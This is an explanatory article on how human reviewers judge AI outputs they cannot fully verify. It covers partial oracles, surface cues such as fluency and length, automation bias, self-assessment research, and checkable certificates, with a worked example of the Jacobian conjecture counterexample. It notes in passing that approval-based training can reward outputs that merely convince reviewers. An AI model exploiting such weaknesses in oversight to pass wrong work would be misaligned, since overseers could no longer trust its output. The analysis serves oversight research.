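# Limits of human plausibility checks on outputs beyond the reviewer's expertise

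## What is a plausibility check, and when is an output beyond the reviewer?

A plausibility check is a judgement of whether a piece of work fits what the person judging it already knows or expects. For example, an editor might question a report that a town of 4,000 people has 9,000 schoolchildren, or an engineer might glance at a colleague's drawing and say the beam looks thin. Neither has redone the work or gone through it line by line. These checks take little effort, and people make them constantly, mostly without noticing.

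AI systems now write programs, mathematical proofs and scientific claims for people who could not have written them. A reviewer, such as a programmer approving a change or a scientist reading a summary of the literature, still has to accept or reject the result. A reviewer is outclassed if they are less skilled at the task than the system that did it. An outclassed reviewer can nearly always still judge whether the output looks right, but the value of that judgment depends on which wrong outputs would look wrong to them.

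### Four other ways to judge an output

The most demanding alternative to a plausibility check is to redo the work and compare the two answers, which takes the same skill as the original and about as much time. A reviewer can instead verify each step. A referee who checks a proof this way need not have had the idea behind it, but must be able to tell whether each inference is valid. A reviewer can also test the product without examining the reasoning, by running a program on an input with a known answer or repeating an experiment. Finally, a reviewer can decide whether to trust the source by asking who produced the work, how often they have been right before, and whether they have a motive to mislead.

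In the psychology of communication, Sperber et al. (2010) draw a similar distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance* between who to believe and what to believe. A plausibility check addresses what to believe. On their account, understanding a sentence calls up a small set of related beliefs, and any contradiction between the new claim and those beliefs emerges as a by-product, without a search of everything the person knows. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so you have to revise something, but the contradiction alone does not settle whether Lucy is wrong about his age or you are wrong about his job.

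Sperber et al. add that people tend to correct their own belief when they hold it weakly and regard the source as an authority. An outclassed reviewer is often in that position. They have few relevant beliefs that an output could contradict, and when an output does contradict one, the system's good record is a reason to accept the output.

### One multiplication, four quick checks

Suppose a reviewer who cannot do long multiplication, or has no time for it, receives the claim that 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,562. The correct product is 7,006,652, so the claim has two neighbouring digits swapped.

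The answer 7,006,562 is about the right size for 1,234 × 5,678, since 1,200 × 5,700 is 6.84 million. The last digit is also right, because 4 × 8 is 32 and the product must therefore end in 2. A third check, casting out nines, adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains. The digits of 1,234 add up to 10, which gives 1, and those of 5,678 add up to 26, which gives 8. The product must therefore reduce to 1 × 8 = 8, and the digits of 7,006,562 add up to 26, which also gives 8.

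Casting out elevens is nearly as easy. The reviewer alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right. For 1,234 this gives 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2, and for 5,678 it gives 8 − 7 + 6 − 5 = 2, so the correct product must give 2 × 2 = 4 or a number that differs from 4 by a multiple of 11. The proposed answer gives 2 − 6 + 5 − 6 + 0 − 0 + 7 = 2, so the reviewer can be certain it is wrong without knowing the right answer.

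| Check | Correct: 7,006,652 | Neighbouring digits swapped: 7,006,562 | Digits two places apart swapped: 7,005,662 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size near 7 million | passes | passes | passes |
| Ends in 2 | passes | passes | passes |
| Casting out nines gives 8 | passes | passes | passes |
| Casting out elevens gives 4 | passes | fails | passes |

The error in the last column passes every check because, as The Math Doctors' *Casting Out Nines* explains, casting out elevens detects swapped digits unless they are an even number of places apart. The last-digit check and casting out nines together miss any error that is a multiple of 90, and the first wrong answer is off by 90. Adding casting out elevens leaves only multiples of 990 undetected, and the second wrong answer is off by 990.

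MathPages puts the chance that a random error passes both the last-digit check and casting out nines at about 1 in 90. By the same reasoning, the chance that it passes all three when casting out elevens is added is about 1 in 990. But people who copy numbers make errors that are not random, such as swapping neighbouring digits, and casting out nines misses every such swap.

In each case, the reviewer has tested a condition that every correct answer meets but some wrong answers also meet. Software engineers call this kind of check a partial oracle, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct. They need partial oracles because nobody knows the right outputs in advance for most real programs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the field, describes this difficulty, known as the oracle problem. One of the review's examples is the condition that any year a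 program reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A program that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year still meets this condition.

A plausibility check can show that an output is wrong but can't prove that it is right. Just and Schweiggert (2011) explain this with the sine function in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*. Every correct implementation satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a program that breaks the equation has a fault, whatever the true values are. But a useless program that returns zero for every input also satisfies the equation.

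Most plausibility checks are weaker than these because their conditions are not theorems. The product must end in 2, but a reviewer only expects a correct proof of a famous conjecture to be longer than five pages, or a real drug effect to be smaller. Correct work sometimes doesn't meet such expectations, so an everyday plausibility check can reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

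A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they reject, and their false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. Both measures come from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, because someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who tosses a coin rejects about half the wrong outputs and half the correct ones, so their decisions give no information about which outputs are wrong.

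The overall share of right verdicts is an even worse guide. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 without reading them is right 95% of the time, with a catch rate of zero. A second reviewer reads everything, catches 60% of the wrong outputs and has a false alarm rate of 10%. That reviewer stops 30 of the 50 errors but also rejects 95 correct outputs, and so is right 88.5% of the time, a lower score than the reviewer who read nothing.

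A reviewer's share of right verdicts is p(1 − F) + (1 − p)C, where p is the share of outputs that are correct, C is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate. A reviewer who accepts everything has a share of p. Another reviewer beats that only if C/F is greater than p/(1 − p), which is 19 when 95% of outputs are correct and 99 when 99% are. An organisation that grades reviewers by their share of right verdicts will come to favour those who accept everything, and more strongly as the system improves.

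The measure is flawed because it treats accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. The careful reviewer cut the share of errors among accepted outputs from 5% to about 2.3%, but raised 95 false alarms. That was worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. This is surely true for a drug dose, but not for a film recommendation.

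A catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Casting out nines catches eight in nine random errors but no swapped digits, so a single catch rate for the method would mislead. Researchers usually measure a catch rate by planting known errors in the material and counting how many get through. Just and Schweiggert did this to partial oracles for image-compression software. They altered the code, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and counted the altered versions that each oracle exposed. To explain the arithmetic, they use an example in which an oracle finds 750 of 882 detectable faults, or 85%. Such a figure applies to real faults only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

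### Inability and inattention

An output is beyond the reviewer when the reviewer lacks the skill or time to verify it. Lacking the skill to produce the output is much more common and does not always prevent verification. Many people who could not solve a hard sudoku can confirm that a finished grid obeys the rules, and some answers in mathematics and programming are as easy to confirm. A reviewer who needs a month to verify a proof but has only an afternoon is no better off that afternoon than one who could never verify it.

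An output can also be partly beyond a reviewer, who may be able to reject an answer that is wildly off but have no way to reject one that is slightly off. An error is gross if the reviewer usually notices it and subtle if the reviewer usually misses it, so the same error can be gross to an expert and subtle to a novice.

A reviewer may also have the skill to check an output but not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutinizing it as carefully as one could. From the outside, this looks the same as inability, because a wrong output gets through in both cases. Rest, an alarm or a reward for vigilance may help a reviewer who was not paying attention, but will not teach the subject to one who does not know it.

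Writers on AI oversight have begun to distinguish inattention from lack of skill. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Inattention mostly impairs detection and lack of skill mostly impairs interpretation, but lack of skill can also impair detection because a novice does not know where to look. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing (EDPS, 2025) lists as separate mistaken assumptions that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have appropriate intentions.

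An experiment with a rigged calculator shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart in practice. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students six short problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students in the first study, the calculator added 15% to two of the answers. One of these was the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The correct answer was 52, but the calculator showed 60. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or overrode the answer. Of those who used the rigged calculator, 21% showed suspicion of the grandmother's age and 7% showed suspicion of the answer to a harder division problem. Among students whose calculator worked properly, under 2% re-entered the first calculation and nobody re-entered the second.

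In a second study the calculator added 120%, which made the grandmother about 114. 61% of users showed suspicion of her age, but still only 15% showed suspicion of the division. More numerate students noticed more in both studies. The researchers then repeated the second study, offering the best performers a chance at a $5 gift card. Scores on the accompanying numeracy test rose, but suspicion of the calculator did not.

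LaCour and colleagues conclude that lack of motivation does not explain the result, but their evidence for this is only fair, because the incentive was a raffle for a $5 card. Inability does not explain everything either, since nearly all of these students could presumably have subtracted 1942 from 1994 on paper. In the studies with the larger error, students were also more likely to be suspicious when the problem was about a grandmother than when it was a bare subtraction. The wording cannot have changed what they knew about arithmetic, but it changed which knowledge came to mind. So besides reviewers who lack the knowledge to catch an error and reviewers who do not look, there are evidently some who look and could catch it, but see nothing in the answer that makes them doubt it.

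### Bainbridge's question

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the people who monitor automated factories, power plants and aircraft, and she also distinguished inattention from inability. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

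Bainbridge described a "more serious irony" that would remain even if the operator's attention were perfect. The automatic system is there because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to make sure it is doing the job well. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge in general terms whether they seem acceptable, which is in effect a plausibility check. But if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not adequate to them, that judgement cannot also separate the good decisions from the bad, so Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task."

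The argument rests on two assumptions, and neither always holds. The first is that approving a decision takes the same judgement as making it, which is false wherever an answer is much easier to confirm than to find. The second is that the computer is used because it is better. Often it is used because it is cheaper, and then the human standard is sound but slow to apply. Even where both assumptions hold, "impossible" is too strong for gross errors, since an operator who doesn't know the best temperature for a reaction can still object to one that would melt the vessel. Where both hold and the error is subtle, her conclusion is hard to avoid.

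She suggested having the computer make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is not the most technically efficient way. This sacrifices some of the benefit of using the machine. She also expected the difficulty to grow, because people learn a process by running it. The people monitoring automated systems in her day were mostly former manual operators, and they relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have.

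Strauch, reviewing the influence of Bainbridge's 1983 paper, subtitled his own *Still Unresolved After All These Years*. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) applies the same irony to AI, where people end up overseeing systems meant to overcome their own imperfections, and gives certain areas of medical diagnosis as a typical case. Oversight has become harder in one respect since 1983. Bainbridge's computers followed rules that engineers had written down, so someone with the right training could check what the machine had done against those rules afterwards, without time pressure. A language model learns from data, and nobody wrote the rules by which it arrives at an answer.

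## What do people judge by when they cannot follow the substance?

Reviewers who cannot follow an argument usually judge it anyway. They rely partly on surface cues, such as fluency, length, formality or citations, which a person can notice without understanding the content. Psychologists have measured the influence of these cues by adding something worthless to a text and seeing whether readers think better of the text.

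### A stray equation and an irrelevant brain scan

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation and described a mathematical model of "sequential effects", both adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

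The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average than the one without. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Those from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those from other fields, such as education, 13.9 points higher. The equation's effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

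The overall effect is modest. Readers differed widely in which abstract they preferred, and if those differences followed a bell curve, they would have favored the abstract with the equation about 59 times in 100 instead of 50. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training could not evaluate the equation, but did not test this. That is probably not the whole explanation, because neither abstract otherwise mentions sequential effects, so even a reader with no mathematics could have seen that the sentence with the equation did not belong. Like many of the students with LaCour's rigged calculator, these readers probably knew enough to object but had nothing to prompt them.

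Weisberg and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008, and *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes and repeats it. Participants read about psychological findings such as the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, in this case that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. A bad explanation only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which added nothing to the reasoning.

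The original participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The brain scans made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the scans than without them.

When Väth and colleagues asked 430 people online to rate explanations from −3 to +3, irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, who pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect on laypeople that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But a study in Göttingen had a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class, on a scale from −2 to +2.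 Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's.

More worryingly, readers made little distinction between explanations and restatements. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap did not grow detectably with expertise. Hopkins and colleagues, however, found a wide gap among experts, with 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones. The evidence is therefore good that expertise protects people from irrelevant neuroscience, but mixed on whether it helps them notice an empty explanation.

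Michael and colleagues (2013) combined earlier data with ten experiments of their own and found that a picture of a brain had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article. There is stronger evidence that length influences people's judgments. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists earlier experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, or ones that merely gave the phenomenon a name. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying.

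These experiments measured how much readers liked a text or agreed with it, so they do not show how often readers catch errors. A reader can like a bad explanation slightly more because of the brain scans and still reject it.

### Does it take skill to recognise skill?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) gives a reason to expect that people will misjudge work they could not have done themselves. Spotting a grammatical error in someone else's sentence takes the same knowledge of grammar as writing a correct one. People who lack a skill therefore make mistakes and fail to recognise both their own and other people's.

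Kruger and Dunning's paper, famous for its results on self-assessment, also tested how well people judge others' work, and those results are more useful to a reviewer. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they invited back the weakest quarter (17 students) and the strongest (19) and asked each student to grade five other students' tests. The correlation between the grades and the true scores was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The weak students misjudged each score by about 3.5 questions on average, and the strong students by about 1.8.

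The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The strong students had seen how many mistakes others made, and raised their estimates of where they ranked. The weak students did not lower their estimates, even though they had just read better work than their own. This evidence is thin because it comes from 36 people. A correlation of 0.37 also means that even the weak students had some idea which tests were better.

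Kruger and Dunning also tested whether teaching people the skill would let them see their errors. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The weakest quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet while the others did an unrelated task, and afterward everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong. In the weakest quarter, students with the training marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, and those without it marked 3.5 accurately. This is good evidence that lack of skill had hidden the errors. But the puzzles all rely on much the same idea, so ten minutes was enough to teach it, and that would not be enough time to teach structural engineering.

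Kruger and Dunning did not apply their argument to fields where doing the work takes something besides knowledge. Basketball coaches who cannot dunk still understand the game, and art appraisers evaluate calligraphy that they lack the steady hand to produce. They also thought that people must know a little about a subject before they can overrate themselves in it. Hardly anyone, for example, imagines they can translate Slovenian proverbs. A reviewer who knows nothing about a subject and admits it may therefore be safer than one who once took an introductory course.

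### What survives the statistical objections

Critics have mostly attacked the self-ratings. Across Kruger and Dunning's tests, the weakest quarter of participants scored at about the 12th percentile on average but rated themselves at about the 62nd. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) summarises a 2002 objection by Krueger and Mueller that combines two ordinary effects.

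Two effects can make low scorers' estimates of their own ability too high compared with their test scores. One is regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day. Even if they judge their usual ability accurately, their estimates will exceed their scores. The other is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of people in general to rate themselves somewhat above the middle.

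In an extreme hypothetical case, nobody in a class has any insight into their own ability, and everyone guesses that they rank at the 65th percentile. The table compares this class with Kruger and Dunning's students, who estimated their rank on a logic test and a grammar test.

| Group | Everyone guesses 65 | Logic test | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter: true percentile | 12.5 | 12 | 10 |
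| Weakest quarter: own estimate | 65 | 62 | 61 |
| Strongest quarter: true percentile | 87.5 | 86 | 89 |
| Strongest quarter: own estimate | 65 | 68 | 70 |

The invented class reproduces most of the pattern, even though its weakest members are no more deluded than its strongest. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) also attribute part of the pattern to the limits of the scale, since someone at the very bottom cannot underestimate their own position.

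The original explanation still has defenders. One of them replied in The Psychologist that the effect is smaller but still present when researchers sort students by their earlier grades instead of by the test whose result the students are estimating. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own intelligence by similar amounts, but *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes this result to how the two researchers recoded the answers.

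Whether weak performers can tell a right answer from a wrong one matters more to a reviewer than whether they overrate themselves. Jansen and colleagues tested this with about 4,000 people in each of two studies, one on grammar and one on logic. In their model, people start with a belief about their own ability and revise it according to how well each question seemed to go. Let P be the chance that someone answers a question correctly, and ε the chance that they are mistaken about whether they did. They believe they were right with probability (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P). If ε is 0.5, this probability is 0.5 whatever P is, so taking the test gives them no reason to change their initial belief about their ability.

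An optimistic starting belief can produce something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern even if everyone is equally good at telling whether they got a question right. But the results favoured a version of the model in which people with low scores are worse at this.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 university students and graduates 90 visual puzzles, each with two possible answers, and asked after every puzzle how confident they were. They measured skill on 48 separate puzzles to limit regression to the mean. Weak performers' confidence was again a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, because they had less information about the puzzles to begin with. They used what they had about as efficiently as anyone else. They were also less confident than the strong performers, however, and McIntosh and colleagues conclude that weak performers'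 well-known overestimation of their own skill is a statistical artefact.

The finding that people with less skill are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones has held up, and it is the one that matters for reviewing. There is little support here for the popular idea that they are also surer than experts. Both of these larger studies asked people about their own answers, so the 36 students who graded other people's tests are still the closest match to a reviewer. Regression to the mean cannot explain why the weak students graded less accurately, because if luck had put some students in the wrong group, the two groups would have graded more alike.

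### Confident readers of AI answers

The weak performers in McIntosh's study felt less sure of themselves, but AI advice can remove that doubt, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, which reports a 2026 experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi. The researchers asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that AI models tend to get wrong, and a model that usually got them wrong, so that trusting it could not be sensible.

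Without the AI, people said they did not know 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With it, they said they did not know 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. If these are shares of all responses, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Some people who would have been right on their own asked the AI and got the answer wrong. Paying participants raised "I don't know" responses only to 8% and accuracy only to 16%.

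The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would be bad, so this experiment cannot show whether AI advice helps people on average. But it shows how rarely people noticed the bad advice. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform has no belief that a wrong answer would contradict. Kruger and Dunning thought people would not be overconfident when they had no idea how to respond, but an AI system gives them a response even then.

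An answer's length and wording also affect how much people trust it. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Steyvers et al. (2025), which found that people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. Phrases such as "I am sure" also raised trust.

Oliveira and colleagues had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Two more academics analysed the evaluations. The answers varied greatly in length. When asked about the rights of bus passengers after a delay, one chatbot wrote 386 words and another wrote 1,551. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, often whether or not the references were relevant or reliable. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief.

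Some questions in the last round were about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly said that no such charter existed, but then listed changes in the field as if there were something to compare. None of the three evaluators objected, although they knew what the study was about.

This is a small qualitative study without effect sizes, and all the evaluators belonged to the research team. The chatbots it tested are out of date, but its observations about readers still apply. The evaluators could have found most of what they missed without expertise. They could have opened a reference to check whether it supported the answer, but a long list of references seems to have made that feel unnecessary.

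### Why fluent prose used to be evidence

Readers had good reason to trust these cues when people wrote everything they read. Writing fluent technical prose took years of study, which also taught the writer to avoid gross errors. A reader who could not follow a paper on immunology could at least infer that its author had studied immunology. A long list of references suggested weeks of reading. People could fake all this, but doing it well took effort and often real knowledge. Alan Sokal, who wrote the deliberately nonsensical paper that the editors of *Social Text* accepted in 1996, was a mathematical physicist.

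Suppose 80% of correct reports used to read fluently, and only 20% of wrong ones did. A reviewer who rejected every clumsy report would have caught 80% of the wrong reports and rejected 20% of the correct ones, without understanding any of them. If half of all reports were correct, 80% of the fluent ones would have been correct.

Now suppose that an AI system writes all the reports, and that 99% of the correct ones and 99% of the wrong ones read fluently. The same reviewer then has a catch rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If half of the reports are correct, half of the fluent ones are correct too, so fluency does not help the reviewer tell correct reports from wrong ones.

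Good writing stops being a useful sign of accuracy when a language model produces the text, because the model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong. As Oliveira and colleagues point out, developers train these models largely to predict the next piece of text, which rewards coherence more directly than truth. Training on human approval can also reward whatever readers find convincing.

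A fluent report is more likely to be right if it comes from a more accurate system, but the reviewer learns this from the system's record, not from the prose. If 95% of a system's reports are correct and nearly all its reports are fluent, about 95% of the fluent ones are correct. Reading for fluency does not help the reviewer find the incorrect 5%.

Length can mislead reviewers. Suppose each statement has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 10 statements is then free of errors about 60% of the time, and an answer with 40 statements only about 13% of the time. A reviewer who has to accept or reject the whole answer should be more suspicious of the longer one, but the experiments suggest that most people will find it more convincing.

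## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Surface cues matter less when an answer is easy to confirm. Most people would need several minutes of trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the numbers are 83 and 97 can multiply them and be sure. The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a number with two 1,000-digit prime factors. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but recovering them from the number alone is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

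A certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work or skill than finding it took. For example, two factors greater than 1 are a certificate that a whole number is not prime. A reviewer who has a certificate does not need to judge the person or system that supplied it. Even a fluent liar cannot produce two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a prime.

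NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, or proof, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Can this school fit its exams into ten days without any pupil having two at once?" is in NP because a finished timetable serves as the certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, there are questions for which a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

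### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some answers, such as the product of two matrices, are quick to check even without a certificate. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices means combining every row of one with every column of the other. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check the result.

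Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. The reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 34 in place of 43. The reviewer might pick any of four columns.

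| Random column r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error survives |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 34) | reviewer catches it |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | error survives |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 84) | reviewer catches it |

The check misses this error half of the time, and it misses no wrong product more often than that. Let D be the difference between the true product and the claimed one. If the claim is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. Multiplying the row of D that contains d by r gives s if the matching entry of r is 0 and s + d if it is 1, where s depends only on the other entries of r. Since s and s + d differ, at most one of them is zero, so the check misses the error at most half of the time.

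Each additional round with a new random column halves the chance of missing an error. After twenty rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the check has used about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. It never rejects a correct answer.

Casting out nines misses swapped digits, so anyone who knows this can get a wrong answer past it every time. Freivalds' guarantee holds for every wrong matrix product, even one that an adversary designed to pass the check, as long as the adversary cannot predict the random columns. The reviewer only has to multiply and add, and doesn't need to know what the matrices are for.

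### A famous conjecture and three points

In July 2026, an answer was found to a question that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Checking it is nearly as easy as multiplying matrices, which is routine work.

A polynomial map turns the coordinates of a point into new coordinates by adding and multiplying. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²) is polynomial, and so is its inverse, which turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant combines a map's partial derivatives, the rates at which each output changes as one input changes, into a single quantity. Where it isn't zero, the map cannot send two different points that are very close together to the same point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, and so never sends any two different points to the same point.

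Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces a version of the Jacobian conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and its current form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, many people claimed to have proved it, including the famous 20th-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but every argument contained a subtle error. In 2004, after spending about a hundred hours checking every detail of the proof, a mathematician announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-variable case. A later comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* says Dean was still trying to repair a flaw in the proof.

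Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation to 19 July 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found a counterexample in three variables with Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map turns (x, y, z) into three new coordinates:

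- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can handle fractions and negative numbers can work out what the map does to three particular points.

| | (0, 0, −1/4) | (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| First coordinate | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
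| Second coordinate | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 |
| Third coordinate | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to all three, which no function can do.

The reviewer must also confirm that the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number, −2, everywhere. This takes a first course in multivariable calculus. The reviewer works out nine partial derivatives, combines them, and checks that every term containing x, y or z cancels. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise". Ramos and colleagues used proof-checking software to confirm both the determinant and the three points.

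The reviewer can also test the determinant at random points. At the point (1, −1, 0), the nine derivatives form the rows (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (8, −3, −1), and their determinant is −2, as it should be. One such test proves little, but the reviewer could draw each coordinate at random from a million values. If the true determinant were a polynomial other than the constant −2, its degree would be at most 18, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma the chance of getting −2 at a point drawn this way would be at most 18 in a million.

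An expert can see at a glance that the map has no polynomial inverse, because its third coordinate factors into x and 2 − 3xy − x²z, and no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can factor like that. Van den Essen (2026) attributes this observation to a former student, Stefan Maubach, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

A plausibility check would probably have counted against the map. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why it looks like a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so one would expect its determinant to be a polynomial of degree up to 18. All 1,329 of that polynomial's coefficients other than the constant term have to be zero, but each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post says 1,299, but the formula next to it gives 1,329. The slip is easy to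 miss and doesn't affect the argument.) A reviewer who also knew how many claims about this conjecture had failed would have had good reason to doubt a new one that arrived on social media, but these doubts don't matter once the calculation confirms the counterexample.

Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, later showed that someone could have found the map by hand. They would choose a simple third coordinate, x + x²y + x³z, assume that the other two contain z only to the first power, and solve for the rest, making the simplest choice at every step. This leads to essentially Alpöge's map. But Van den Essen started from the published answer, and a person without it would not have known which simple choices to make.

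### Claims that rarely have a short certificate

A single map showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three variables. Proving it true in two variables requires ruling out infinitely many possible counterexamples. Segre, Gröbner and Dean all attempted proofs of this kind, which a reviewer can check only by working through a long argument.

Claims that something does not exist are generally hard to check. One input that breaks into a program is enough to show that the program has a security flaw, but showing that it has no exploitable flaw requires ruling out every possible input. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take around 10²² years. A proof can cover all of these inputs at once, but someone has to define exactly what counts as a flaw and find the proof.

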